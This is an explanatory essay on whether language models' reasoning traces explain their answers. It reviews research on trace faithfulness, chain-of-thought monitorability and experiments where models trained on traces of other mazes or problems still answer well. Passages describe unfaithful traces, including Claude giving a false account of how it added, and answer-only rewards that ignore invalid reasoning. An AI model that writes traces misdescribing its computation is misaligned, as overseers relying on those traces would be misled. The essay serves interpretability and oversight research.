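# Do reasoning tokens explain what a model computes when their content is unrelated to the task?

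## What would it take for a model's intermediate tokens to explain its answer?

A large language model is a program that continues text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It usually does better on a hard question if it writes other tokens, called intermediate tokens, before its answer. The sequence of intermediate tokens for one problem is a trace. A trace that reads as step-by-step reasoning in ordinary language is called a chain of thought.

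People read a model's reasoning trace as a report of how it reached its answer, because the trace comes before the answer, tends to improve it, and often looks like a person's working. Many researchers read it this way too. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify 1,000 papers on chain of thought from 2024 and 2025, and estimated that 21.7% of them make a central claim that depends on the trace reflecting the model's internal computation.

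Some experiments cast doubt on that reading. Small models that learned to write the search steps for a different maze still solve the maze they are given. Some large models answer more questions correctly after a row of dots or a count from 1 to 100, even though a row of dots does not explain an answer. What these results imply for ordinary traces depends on how writing a token affects the model's later computation, and on what we mean by calling a trace an explanation.

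### How a transformer writes one token

Nearly all leading language models are transformers. A transformer first turns each token of the text so far into a vector, a list of numbers that may have hundreds of entries in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. Each token's vector then passes through a stack of layers (GPT-3 has 96), and each layer adds its result to the vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this vector the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Information stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it.

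A layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions: it works out how much weight each earlier position should get, and copies a weighted mix of what it finds there into the current vector. A feed-forward network then processes each position separately. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the whole update in one line, where h(ℓ) is the residual stream at one position after layer ℓ:

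h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention update + feed-forward update

After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

At each earlier position, attention uses a key, which helps set the weight, and a value, which is the material to copy. These do not change once the model has computed them, so the software stores them for reuse in the key-value cache.

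Each written token produces a visible word and a column of hidden states, one per layer, which the model can use through attention when it processes later tokens. These states depend on all the earlier text as well as on the word itself, so a dot after a question about Mozart's age at death has different hidden states from a dot after a question about the atomic number of tungsten. In *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference*, Boman (2026) distinguishes the token history, the internal work state (which includes the cache) and the text on the screen, and points out that later steps run on the token history, not the displayed text.

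*State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) is consistent with this. It correctly describes tokens as the only thing that persists from one step to the next, because the cache contains nothing that the model could not recompute from them. But the model would recompute it from the whole text, including the question. The states at a dot's position can therefore hold a half-finished calculation about Mozart, even though the dot alone carries no information about him. So the lack of content in the dots does not show that no computation happens at their positions.

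Information moves only forward along the text and upward through the layers. Later positions can use a result that first forms in layer 60 only from layer 61 up, unless the model writes it down as a token, which then enters again at the bottom layer. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that, because of this restriction, any sufficiently long series of dependent steps has to pass through the written trace at some point. This is probably the best general reason to expect traces for hard problems to contain something informative. Korbak and colleagues also note that the argument does not guarantee that a person can understand what the model wrote, or that the trace contains all the relevant reasoning.

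### How models come to write traces

*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) dates the practice to 2022, when researchers found that prompting a model for step-by-step solutions raised its scores on many reasoning tasks. The instruction "Let's think step by step" was enough to raise them. A method called STaR soon brought traces into training by having a model write solutions and training it further on the ones that ended in the right answer.

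*Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2026) lists several sources of example traces for training: human annotators, classical search programs that log each move, and, increasingly, language models themselves. The search logs play a modest role in commercial models, but they matter here because a program can check them line by line. They also explain why the paper prefers the neutral term "intermediate tokens", since a term like "thinking trace" assumes that the tokens record thinking, which is in dispute.

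Reasoning models add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem several times and training makes the successful attempts more likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes this process for a model called R1-Zero. The developers sampled 16 attempts per question and scored each on whether the final answer was right and whether the reasoning and answer were inside the required tags. They subtracted the group's average from each score and divided by the group's standard deviation, and training made the above-average attempts more likely. Accuracy on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The score did not depend on the text between the reasoning tags, so a correctly tagged attempt with the right answer would have received full marks even if its reasoning was nonsense.

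Some training does grade the reasoning tokens. R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its traces, so for the released R1, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the target language, which slightly reduced performance. R1's safety reward also covered the whole response, including the reasoning. The language reward makes traces easier to read, but neither reward tested whether a trace was a correct derivation. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes cases where traces were graded by accident. Process supervision methods grade individual steps, though Puduppully and colleagues note that the prominent published recipes leave them out.

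### Useful, valid, depended on, faithful

The claim that a trace t explains the answer y to a question x can mean at least four things.

The trace is **useful** if it raises the chance of a correct answer:

P(correct | x, t) > P(correct | x)

Researchers measure this by comparing accuracy over many questions with and without traces. Kambhampati and colleagues propose an inequality of the same form for any text added to a prompt, and stress that it doesn't require the added text to be readable by humans.

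The trace is **valid** if a checker accepts t as a derivation of y from x. No one has a reliable mechanical checker for ordinary English, so researchers use artificial problems that come with a checker. Puduppully and colleagues use iGSM, a generator of school-style arithmetic problems that records which quantity depends on which. In one of their problems, each salt marsh has 21 manatees, and each manatee has 21 salivary glands and 18 ilea (a part of the gut). All arithmetic is modulo 23, so each manatee has 21 + 18 = 16 of these organs. The checker verifies that the trace defines every name before using it, that each step uses exactly the quantities the problem prescribes, that the arithmetic is right, and that the last step defines the quantity to be found. If a trace added the number of manatees, instead of the number of glands, to the number of ilea, it would also reach 16, but the checker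 would reject it for using the wrong quantity. The checker doesn't check which operation combines two quantities, so a trace can occasionally pass with a wrong answer.

The answer y has a **causal dependence** on the trace t if changing t changes y. An experimenter can change the words of the trace, or keep the words and overwrite the hidden states at their positions. For changes to the words, Boman suggests comparing the model's direct answer with the answers it gives after its own trace, a correct trace inserted by hand, a slightly corrupted trace, and an irrelevant trace of the same length. The two kinds of test may disagree. For example, replacing dots with a count could leave the answer unchanged even if overwriting the hidden states at the dots changes it.

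The trace is **faithful** if it describes the process that produced y. For Barez and colleagues, this means the trace describes a correct causal abstraction of the computation. It may leave out most of the detail, but it must name the factors that mattered and get the relations between them right. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a test by requiring that the model's internal activity encode the content of a step and that this encoding contribute causally to the output.

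Barez and colleagues break faithfulness down into causal relevance of the steps, causal dependence of the conclusion, completeness and soundness. They call soundness "not a strict requirement", since a model may itself reason badly, but also count it among conditions that are jointly necessary. It seems cleaner to group soundness with validity, because an accurate account of a bad method is faithful but invalid.

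A single sum is enough to distinguish the four. Suppose a model is asked for 36 + 59, and it gets such sums right 80% of the time when it answers directly and 90% of the time after a row of dots (the percentages are invented). The dots are useful, but they don't derive 95, and any checker would reject them.

Now suppose the model writes a valid trace: 6 + 9 = 15, so put down 5 and carry 1, then 3 + 5 + 1 = 9, giving 95. If we change the 15 to a 16 and let the model continue from there, it may well still answer 95, because it can do the sum without the working. In that case, the answer does not depend on the trace.

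Suppose the model does answer 96 after the edit. Its answer then depends on the trace, but the model may not have done the sum by carrying the 1. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) summarises research into the internal computation Claude 3.5 Haiku used to add these same two numbers without written working. The researchers found parallel paths, one estimating the rough size of the total and another fixing the last digit. When they asked the model how it had reached 95, it described carrying the 1. The model gave that description after answering, so it was not part of a trace, but the same mismatch could arise inside one. A model could produce each written digit by estimate and last-digit lookup, surround the digits with words about carrying, and read the digits back when composing its answer. Editing the digits would then change the answer, even though the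 words about carrying were false.

Levy and colleagues give a neater example of an answer that depends on intermediate tokens but is not explained by them. In the Catalan sequence, each term is calculated from all the earlier ones by a fixed formula, so a program that writes 1, 1, 2, 5, 14 and then 42 needs every earlier number to calculate 42. But the list does not show the formula, and quite different programs could have written it. Another program might add ten to each number before writing it and subtract ten before using it. It would write 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52 and work just as well, but its output would mislead anyone who assumed it calculated with the numbers as written.

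Reasoning tokens faithfully explain the computation in some cases but not in others, so the same paper's blanket claim that they do not is too strong. When Claude had to work out the square root of 0.64, Anthropic found internal features for the square root of 64, which matched the step in the trace. When Claude had to find the cosine of a large number, its trace described a calculation, but the researchers found no evidence that it had run one. A reader might find both traces equally convincing.

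### What a monitor needs

Safety researchers often care instead about monitorability, which is whether a reader, human or automatic, can use a trace to predict or detect what the model is doing, such as cheating on a test. Li and colleagues call a behaviour monitorable for a given class of monitors when a monitor in that class detects it more accurately than a baseline on held-out cases. The same trace can therefore be monitorable for one monitor but not for another. Monitorability also depends on which text the monitor gets. Some companies hide the raw trace and release a summary, which may omit hesitations and reversals that would be useful to a monitor.

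The false story about carrying is quite good for monitoring, because it lets a reader predict that the model will answer 95, and that it will answer 96 if the 59 becomes a 60. By contrast, the numbers written by the Catalan program that adds ten contain all the information needed, but a reader without the key misreads them.

Li and colleagues found a similar gap in a DeepSeek model that looked for security flaws in code. Suppressing an internal direction that they had linked to identifying a vulnerability changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for random directions. This is weak evidence (p = 0.051) that the stated step has some causal role. A jury of three OpenAI models then judged the DeepSeek model's analyses, given the code, the trace, the answer and a reference answer. The jury matched the human labels 42% of the time, while always guessing the most common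 label would have scored 53%. In a separate study of factual questions with hints from an authority, a monitor could distinguish changed answers from unchanged ones, but seven analyses of the model's internals failed to isolate a compact mechanism. A rule that used only the final answer did as well as the monitor, so the trace may have contributed nothing.

The word "faithfulness" sometimes refers to how well a trace predicts a model's answers, rather than whether it describes how the model computes them. In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026), the faithfulness test gives a predictor the model's answer and trace for one question and asks it to predict the model's answer to a similar, altered question. The monitorability test uses an intervention to shift the model's answer and checks whether a monitor that reads only the trace notices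 the influence. Both are sensible things to measure, but a model that falsely claims to add by carrying digits would do well on the faithfulness test, because its account correctly predicts its answers to similar sums. A high score is evidence that the trace predicts answers, and showing that it also describes the mechanism takes a further argument. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) avoids this problem by making monitorability itself the target. It scores legibility, roughly whether a reader can follow the trace, and coverage, roughly whether the trace contains the needed reasoning.

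### Traces that are not about the problem

Researchers have tried several kinds of unrelated or damaged content, and they differ in ways that matter.

Filler tokens are a fixed sequence with no information about the problem. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) uses dots, counting and the alphabet. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) compares 17 types, including Fibonacci numbers and the names of animals, fruits and colours. Usually the experimenter inserts the filler between the question and the answer, and the model has had no special training to use it.

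A swapped trace is well formed but belongs to another problem. Puduppully and colleagues train a small model on many examples, each pairing a problem and its correct answer with a trace from an independently generated problem. The trained model then writes its own trace for a new problem. A shuffled trace is milder because it keeps the right tokens and puts only some of them in random order, so the relevant quantities still appear.

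Some intermediate tokens are learned and have no ordinary meaning. Brauer and colleagues cite earlier work in which models trained from the start with a special pause token improved on a range of benchmarks, but results were mixed when the token was added only in later fine-tuning. Other systems replace words with vectors that match no entry in the vocabulary. These vectors can differ from problem to problem and may encode a great deal, even though a person can't read them.

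Unrelated traces are a limiting case for the idea that traces explain answers, because words that are not about the problem cannot describe how the model solved it. When the experimenter supplies the filler, the same hundred dots follow every question, so nobody could tell from the dots which question was asked. Swapped traces could explain slightly more, because the model writes them and some feature of them could vary with the problem. In one of the iGSM variants, the borrowed trace has as many operations as the correct one would, so its length carries some information about the problem.

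When a trace unrelated to the task raises accuracy, it is useful but not faithful, and we can know this without examining the model's internals. One such case is enough to show that a trace that helps does not necessarily report how the model reached its answer. It does not show how often this happens when the trace is about the problem, since a model that can compute over dots may still use words when it has them.

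## Can a model solve a maze while writing the search for another maze?

Mazes are good for testing unrelated traces because a standard algorithm can log each move of its search and a program can check the log. In *Beyond Semantics*, Stechly, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) trained some small transformers on the correct log for each maze and others on logs from different mazes. The models trained on logs from other mazes solved most kinds of maze about as often as the models trained on correct logs, and some kinds far more often. The journal version (Valmeekam, 2026) adds experiments on reinforcement learning and trace length.

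### A* search and its trace

The algorithm is A* (pronounced "A star"), which finds a shortest route from a start to a goal. For each cell n that it discovers, it computes a score:

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

Here g(n) is the number of steps from the start to n, and h(n) is an estimate of the number of steps from n to the goal. In these experiments, h is the horizontal distance to the goal plus the vertical distance, ignoring walls. The only moves are up, down, left and right, so no route can be shorter than this estimate. When h never overestimates the remaining distance, A* always finds a shortest route.

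A* keeps two lists. The open list holds cells it has discovered but not yet explored from, and the closed list holds cells it has finished exploring from. At each step, A* moves the open cell with the lowest f to the closed list and adds that cell's free neighbours to the open list. It stops when it moves the goal to the closed list, then traces the route back from the goal by going from each cell to the one that led to it.

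Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond A*, turned this process into text. Their program prints a "create" line when a cell joins the open list and a "close" line when a cell moves to the closed list. Each line gives the cell's two coordinates and then g and h, with a "c" in front to show that they are costs. One of their examples is a 3 × 3 maze with the start at (0, 2) and the goal at (1, 0). This is its whole trace:

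| Trace | What happens |
|---|---|
| create 0 2 c0 c3 | The start joins the open list, three steps from the goal |
| close 0 2 c0 c3 | A* explores from the start |
| create 0 1 c1 c2 | The start has one free neighbour, because (1, 2) is a wall |
| close 0 1 c1 c2 | A* explores from (0, 1) |
| create 0 0 c2 c1 | First new neighbour |
| create 1 1 c2 c1 | Second new neighbour, with the same f |
| close 0 0 c2 c1 | A* breaks the tie in favour of (0, 0) |
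| create 1 0 c3 c0 | The goal joins the open list |
| close 1 0 c3 c0 | A* closes the goal and stops |

The plan follows: (0, 2), (0, 1), (0, 0), (1, 0). Every cell here has f = 3, so the search never has to return to an earlier cell. In a large maze with dead ends, the search repeatedly returns to cells it discovered much earlier, and the trace can run to thousands of tokens.

Lehnert and colleagues trained transformers to write the trace of an A* search and then the plan. These models found optimal plans more often than larger models that wrote only the plan, even with a tenth of the training data. In one set of tests, they reproduced the A* trace token for token on more than 90% of new mazes. Lehnert and colleagues described this training as teaching the model to imitate the computation of A*. They had no comparison model trained on traces of the wrong maze, so they couldn't tell whether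 the traces helped because their content taught the algorithm.

### The mazes and the checker

Stechly and colleagues used the design of a small open language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, but cut its vocabulary to 944 tokens, which left about 380 million parameters. They started from random parameters and trained the models only on mazes. Each main training set had 500,000 mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. Each example contained the start, the goal, the walls, a trace and a correct plan. In testing, a plan counted as correct if it moved only between adjacent free cells and ended at the goal, even if it wasn't the shortest.

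Stechly and colleagues generated mazes in five ways. Wilson's algorithm, Kruskal's algorithm and randomised depth-first search produce mazes without loops, so only one route reaches the goal without doubling back. Kruskal's tends to make short dead ends, depth-first search makes long corridors, and Wilson's samples evenly from all possible loop-free mazes. The other two methods allow loops. A "drunkard's walk" makes cave mazes by carving a random path through solid wall. Lehnert and colleagues' method makes random-wall mazes by turning 30% to 50% of the cells into walls at random and discarding any maze that is unsolvable or too easy. Stechly and colleagues trained one set of models on Wilson mazes and another on random-wall mazes, then tested both sets on 1,000 mazes of each kind.

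Their checker reads a trace from the top and keeps its own open and closed lists. It looks for seven kinds of error, which would look like this in the 3 × 3 maze:

| Error | Example |
|---|---|
| Parsing error | "create 0 1 c1", with a number missing |
| Wall exploration | "create 1 2 c1 c2", which is a wall |
| Invalid neighbour | Creating (0, 0) straight after closing (0, 2), two cells away |
| Not in open list | Closing (1, 1) before creating it |
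| Already closed | Closing (0, 1) twice |
| Goal not reached | Stopping after closing (0, 0) |
| Trace–plan mismatch | Writing the trace above and then a plan that goes through (1, 1) |

The plan in the last row is legal and as short as the other one, so it would count as correct. But the trace before it would count as invalid, because the search reached the goal through (0, 0).

The test is strict in that one error among thousands of tokens makes a trace invalid, but the seven types of error it counts don't include wrong costs or choosing a cell whose f isn't the lowest. A valid trace is therefore a legal search of the right maze, but may not be the one A* would have run.

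### Models that learned from correct traces

Each entry below shows the percentage of mazes solved, followed in brackets by the percentage of correct plans that had a valid trace.

| Test mazes | Model trained on Wilson mazes | Model trained on random-wall mazes |
|---|---|---|
| Wilson | 79.9 (97.7) | 40.8 (89.0) |
| Kruskal | 83.2 (97.2) | 44.6 (93.0) |
| Depth-first | 54.0 (92.0) | 19.9 (85.4) |
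| Cave | 0.0 | 62.1 (85.2) |
| Random-wall | 0.0 | 56.2 (81.1) |

Stechly and colleagues argue that if valid traces reliably predicted success, the figures in brackets would all be 100. The model trained on Wilson mazes nearly meets this demanding standard when tested on Wilson mazes. The model trained on random-wall mazes supports their argument better, because almost a fifth of its correct plans for random-wall mazes followed an invalid trace.

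Their error counts also allow a check in the other direction. Over all five kinds of maze, the random-wall model wrote an invalid trace about 60% of the time, and by their figures only about a tenth of those responses ended in a correct plan. So for this model an invalid trace was a good warning of a wrong answer. (Valid traces nearly always came with correct plans, but that is almost true by definition, since the checker requires the plan to match the trace.)

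The most common fault was a parsing error, which occurred in 31% of that model's responses. Another 18% closed a cell that was not in the open list, and in 7% the search was legal but the plan did not match it. Stechly and colleagues take this mismatch as a lack of faithfulness. It bears more directly on causal dependence, because the model cannot simply have copied the route its trace found. It might still have used the trace and made a mistake copying the route.

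In a second experiment, the researchers trained a separate model on 50,000 Wilson mazes whose correct traces had 1,000 to 3,500 tokens, with equal numbers in each 500-token band. They then tested it on mazes with shorter and longer traces.

| Length of the correct trace | Mazes solved | Valid traces among correct plans |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 tokens | 72.8% | 93.2% |
| 1,000–3,500 (training range) | 67.8% | 87.9% |
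| 3,500–4,000 | 35.0% | 61.7% |
| 4,000–4,500 | 16.2% | 51.8% |

A longer trace has more chances for error, so validity should fall somewhat even if nothing else changes. But a constant error rate per token would lower validity from 87.9% only to somewhere in the 70s. The rest of the fall probably comes from the model working outside its training range. The final figure is imprecise because the model solved only 81 of the 500 mazes in the hardest group.

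Stechly and colleagues conclude that the model learned the style of the algorithm without its mechanism. The results are consistent with this, but also with a model that follows the search imperfectly and recovers from its mistakes. If a trace wrongly closes a cell in a distant dead end, the search has still found the route, and the plan can still depend on that search. As long as the traces are mostly correct, it is hard to tell whether their correctness matters.

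There were already hints that a model might not need complete search traces to learn from. Stechly and colleagues cite Dualformer, a successor to the models of Lehnert and colleagues. Dualformer learned from A* traces with arbitrary steps missing, and it outperformed models that learned from the full traces.

### Traces from other mazes

To remove the relevant content altogether, Stechly and colleagues kept the 500,000 mazes and their correct plans but shuffled the traces among them. A model might see the walls of one maze, then a complete and well-formed search of another maze with a different start and goal, then the correct plan for the first. They also trained a model on Wilson mazes and plans with no traces at all. These are the percentages of mazes solved:

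| Training data | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Cave | Random-wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson, plans only | 10.0 | 6.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Wilson, correct traces | 79.9 | 83.2 | 54.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Wilson, swapped traces | 83.3 | 85.0 | 52.6 | 11.7 | 0.2 |
| Random-wall, correct traces | 40.8 | 44.6 | 19.9 | 62.1 | 56.2 |
| Random-wall, swapped traces | 45.8 | 51.0 | 29.0 | 95.4 | 89.1 |

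None of the swapped models' traces were valid. They usually failed almost immediately, because the model started exploring from a cell that wasn't the start of the maze it was given. In about 60% of responses the first error was closing a cell that was not in the open list, and in at least 30% it was stepping into a wall. The model then wrote a correct plan for the maze it was given.

The differences among the Wilson-trained models on loop-free mazes are too small to mean much. The gap between 83.3% and 79.9% is 34 mazes in 1,000, and the paper reports one training run per model. The difference is larger on the cave mazes, where the model trained on correct Wilson traces solved none and the one trained on swapped traces solved 11.7%.

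Swapping the traces helped most when models were trained on random-wall mazes, raising accuracy by 33 points on both cave and random-wall mazes. Only the cave mazes were out of distribution, so better generalisation can't fully explain the gains. Stechly and colleagues repeated these runs with new random starting parameters, and repeated the swapped run with a different shuffle of the traces. On random-wall mazes, the two models with correct traces solved 56.2% and 64.9%, and the three with swapped traces solved between 86.4% and 89.1%. On Wilson mazes, the gap was a few points and could be noise.

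For the repeat with new starting parameters, the validity figures seem to be percentages of all mazes, not of correct plans as in the original run. They are close to the accuracy figures for every kind of maze; on Wilson mazes, validity is 42.6% and accuracy is 43.3%. If this reading is right, about 98% of the correct plans on Wilson mazes had valid traces, and about 91% on random-wall mazes, both higher than before. The link between validity and correctness in these models seems to vary a good deal from one training run to another.

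A model trained to write swapped traces solved far more mazes than one trained to answer directly, so the traces were useful, but they were neither valid nor faithful. The experiment doesn't show whether the plan depends on the trace, because the researchers trained separate models from scratch, each of which wrote the kind of trace it had learned to write, rather than editing a trained model's traces. A model that learned from correct traces might well fail if given the search for another maze. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes Kambhampati's lab as replacing a model's correct traces with irrelevant ones without harming its performance, which sounds as if the lab did edit them.

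The experiment also doesn't show what the swapped traces contributed. It didn't include a model trained to write blank tokens of the same length, so the gain over plans alone could come from extra computation at the additional positions, from practice at predicting text about mazes, or from something else about the traces. The model trained only on plans may also be a weak baseline. Lehnert and colleagues found that such models improved greatly with more data and, at the largest training sizes, caught up with the worst of their trace-writing models. The experiment does show that a trace can help without describing a search of the right maze.

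In places, Stechly and colleagues claim only that intermediate tokens need not have a meaning that people can interpret, and they accept that the tokens can have one. The maze results support this well. The paper also suggests that any match between a trace and the model's computation may be a coincidence of the training data. The results give less support to this stronger suggestion, because nobody looked inside these models to see what they were computing.

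### Mixing correct and swapped traces

Stechly and colleagues used 50,000 Wilson mazes to test how accuracy changes as swapped traces replace correct ones. Accuracy fell at first and then rose, and the model with every trace swapped matched or exceeded the accuracy of the model with none swapped. Models with a quarter, a half and three quarters of their traces swapped solved 64.7%, 61.8% and 60.0% of Wilson mazes. If correct traces taught the model something that swapped traces could not, accuracy should have fallen steadily as more traces were swapped.

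The authors infer that consistency matters more than correctness, which seems reasonable. In a mixed training set, nothing about a maze indicates whether its trace will be about that maze or another, so the model has to learn both kinds of trace without any cue for which to produce. A model trained on only one kind doesn't have this problem. The three mixed results are close together, though, so the exact shape of the dip deserves little weight.

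Trace validity changed much more than accuracy, so one could hardly tell from the models' success rates how much their traces differed. Of the correct plans, 84.9% had valid traces when a quarter of the training traces were swapped, 81.2% when half were, and 30.3% when three quarters were.

### Reinforcement learning on correct plans

Stechly and colleagues also trained their maze models with reinforcement learning, which might push a model towards traces that make sense. They used the method behind DeepSeek's R1-Zero, with 10,000 new mazes for each of the main models. The table shows each model's results at the start of this training and at the last checkpoint, on the kind of maze it was trained on.

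| Model | Mazes solved | Valid traces among correct plans |
|---|---|---|
| Wilson, correct traces | 79.9% → 89.6% | 97.1% → 98.2% |
| Wilson, swapped traces | 83.3% → 99.5% | 0% → 0% |
| Random-wall, correct traces | 56.2% → 89.1% | 81.1% → 43.4% |
| Random-wall, swapped traces | 89.1% → 98.5% | 0% → 0% |
| Wilson, a quarter swapped | 64.7% → 82.5% | 84.9% → 91.9% |
| Wilson, half swapped | 61.8% → 87.9% | 81.2% → 73.6% |
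| Wilson, three quarters swapped | 60.0% → 91.2% | 30.3% → 13.2% |

(The first model's starting validity is 97.7% elsewhere in the paper.)

All seven models became more accurate. The swapped Wilson model's accuracy rose from 83.3% to 99.5% while it still wrote searches of other mazes, and it ended up much more accurate than the model that had learned from correct traces.

The random-wall model with correct traces is the most troubling case for anyone who reads traces. Before reinforcement learning, it produced a correct plan with a valid trace on about 46% of random-wall mazes, and a correct plan with an invalid trace on about 11%. Afterwards, the first figure fell to about 39% and the second rose to about 50%, so the whole improvement came from plans that followed invalid traces. Across all five kinds of maze, the share of its responses whose first error was closing a cell not in the open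 list rose from 18% to 40%.

A reward that depends only on the final answer doesn't penalize invalid traces, and this model's traces became less valid. But the Wilson model trained on correct traces kept its very high validity, and the model with a quarter of its traces swapped produced noticeably more valid traces than before, so the paper's summary that reinforcement learning brought no improvement in validity is a little too strong. The paper reports only one reinforcement learning run for each model, so it is hard to say why validity rises or falls. Among the three mixed models, validity fell in the two trained on more swapped traces, so the original training mix may matter.

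### Do harder mazes get longer traces?

Many people treat the length of a trace as a measure of how much thinking a problem needed. Mazes allow a direct test of this, because the number of operations A* performs is a natural measure of a maze's difficulty for this kind of search. *Performative Thinking?* (Palod, Stechly and colleagues, 2025) compared this number with the length of the traces that a model wrote after training on 500,000 Wilson mazes with correct traces.

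The researchers first tested the model on the easiest problems they could devise, grids with a thick border of wall and no obstacles inside. In one example, the start is at (18, 11) and the goal is at (15, 12), four moves away. A* solves it in 25 lines, or 125 tokens. The model solved 5 of the 100 grids. On some of the easiest, it kept writing until it reached its limit of 32,000 tokens without producing a correct plan.

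Stechly and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.98 between the length of the model's trace and the length of the correct trace on new Wilson mazes, but only 0.02 on random-wall mazes.

Palod and colleagues conclude that trace length reflects how far a problem is from the training data, and that the good match on Wilson mazes comes from approximate recall. The empty rooms are strong evidence against reading a long trace as a sign of a hard problem, since few mazes could be easier and the model had not been trained on anything like them. The 0.02 for random-wall mazes is weaker evidence because the model solved none of them, so the figure describes only failed attempts, which could be any length. The researchers also had no numerical measure of distance from the training data, only kinds of maze that they judged to be nearer or further away. On mazes the model could solve, trace length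 was an excellent guide to difficulty, whatever the reason, but length alone doesn't show whether a problem was hard or merely unfamiliar.

### A larger model that already knew language

All the models so far were trained from scratch on mazes alone. Stechly and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a general language model with eight billion parameters, on 50,000 Wilson mazes. This time the traces were in stilted English, with sentences about adding a node to the open list at a certain cost. The figures are percentages of mazes solved.

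| Fine-tuning | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Cave | Random-wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 14.5 | 0.2 |
| Plans only | 99.7 | 98.5 | 78.2 | 61.5 | 0.2 |
| Correct traces | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.3 | 53.4 | 6.0 |
| Swapped traces | 98.0 | 98.2 | 76.6 | 38.1 | 0.7 |

The paper describes these results as preliminary and largely consistent with the earlier ones, because swapped traces brought large gains over the model without fine-tuning. But plans alone brought gains just as large. Swapped traces did no better than plans alone on four of the five kinds of maze, and did much worse on cave mazes. On random-wall mazes they scored 0.7% against 0.2%, a difference of five mazes if the test sets again had a thousand mazes each. By the standard of the earlier experiment, swapped traces weren't useful to this model.

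With correct traces, accuracy on depth-first mazes rose to 99.3%, compared with 78.2% with plans alone and 76.6% with swapped traces, and every correct plan came with a valid trace. Correct traces made little difference on Wilson and Kruskal mazes, where the model was already close to perfect, and on cave mazes plans alone did best. The paper suggests that Qwen may have seen maze problems in its original training and needed only to learn the format of the answer. That could explain why plans alone worked so well, but not why the content of the trace mattered on depth-first mazes.

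The researchers Quanta Magazine interviewed all accepted that negative findings, especially from smaller open models, may not always apply to the newest systems. In the maze study, part of the finding already does not hold at eight billion parameters. The small models show that a transformer can learn to solve one problem while writing about another, but the larger model did much better on long corridors when its trace was about the maze it was solving.

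## Does the maze result hold for other tasks?

The maze result does not hold for grade-school arithmetic. Puduppully and colleagues trained small models on traces from unrelated problems, as Stechly and colleagues did with mazes, and these models answered slightly fewer questions correctly than a model that wrote no trace. Traces with scrambled opening sentences worked almost as well as correct ones, although none of the scrambled traces was valid. Results from question answering and competition mathematics are mixed, and most of those experiments used damaged traces that were still about the problem.

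### The manatee problem

In *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) created the iGSM problems to study how models learn school arithmetic. They concluded that models trained on these problems learn to reason, partly because the models solved problems longer than any in their training and left out unnecessary steps. Puduppully and colleagues later used iGSM to test that conclusion.

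The earlier manatee problem gives four facts. Each manatee has as many salivary glands as each salt marsh has manatees. Each manatee has 18 ilea. Each estuary has 2 walruses. Each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than each manatee has ilea. The question is how many organs a salt marsh has. As before, only the remainder after dividing by 23 counts.

| Quantity | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Ilea per manatee | 18 |
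| Manatees per salt marsh | 3 + 18 = 21 |
| Glands per manatee | 21 |
| Organs per manatee | 21 + 18 = 39, which leaves 16 |
| Organs per salt marsh | 21 × 16 = 336, which leaves 14 |

The walruses are a distraction. No sentence mentions the last two quantities, so the model has to infer them from the fact that marshes contain animals and animals contain organs.

The difficulty measure, called "op", is the number of operations in the correct derivation. Combining t inputs takes t − 1 additions or multiplications, and a quantity that is simply given or copied still counts as one operation:

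op(quantity) = max(1, t − 1)

A problem's op is the sum over all the quantities it needs. Each of the five steps above counts once, so this problem has op = 5.

For example, the checker would reject a trace for this problem that gave 21 × 16 as 15 or stopped after finding that one manatee has 16 organs.

Puduppully and colleagues trained each 124-million-parameter model from scratch on about 51 million freshly generated problems with up to 15 operations. The models differed only in the traces that came with those problems. The researchers then tested each model on 4,096 new problems at each level of difficulty. About 15% of the answers are 0, because a zero in a chain of multiplications makes every later result zero. A score near 15% is therefore no better than always answering 0.

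### Traces from other problems did not help

These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | 15 operations | 20 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 |
| 10% shuffled | 99.9 | 98.5 | 83.9 |
| 30% shuffled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 43.5 |
| 50% shuffled | 93.5 | 42.9 | 18.4 |
| 75% shuffled | 83.1 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| 100% shuffled | 66.6 | 4.8 | 1.8 |
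| Swapped | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 |
| Swapped, matched for operations | 81.4 | 19.2 | 16.1 |
| None | 87.6 | 24.7 | 18.0 |

Puduppully and colleagues stress that the swapped model answered 82% of problems in the training range correctly even though every trace it wrote was about something else, but the model with no trace scored 88%. More than half of these test problems need five operations or fewer, and the model can solve nearly all of those without a trace. The gap is widest on medium-length problems. With ten operations, the model with no trace solved 58.2% and the swapped model 36.6%.

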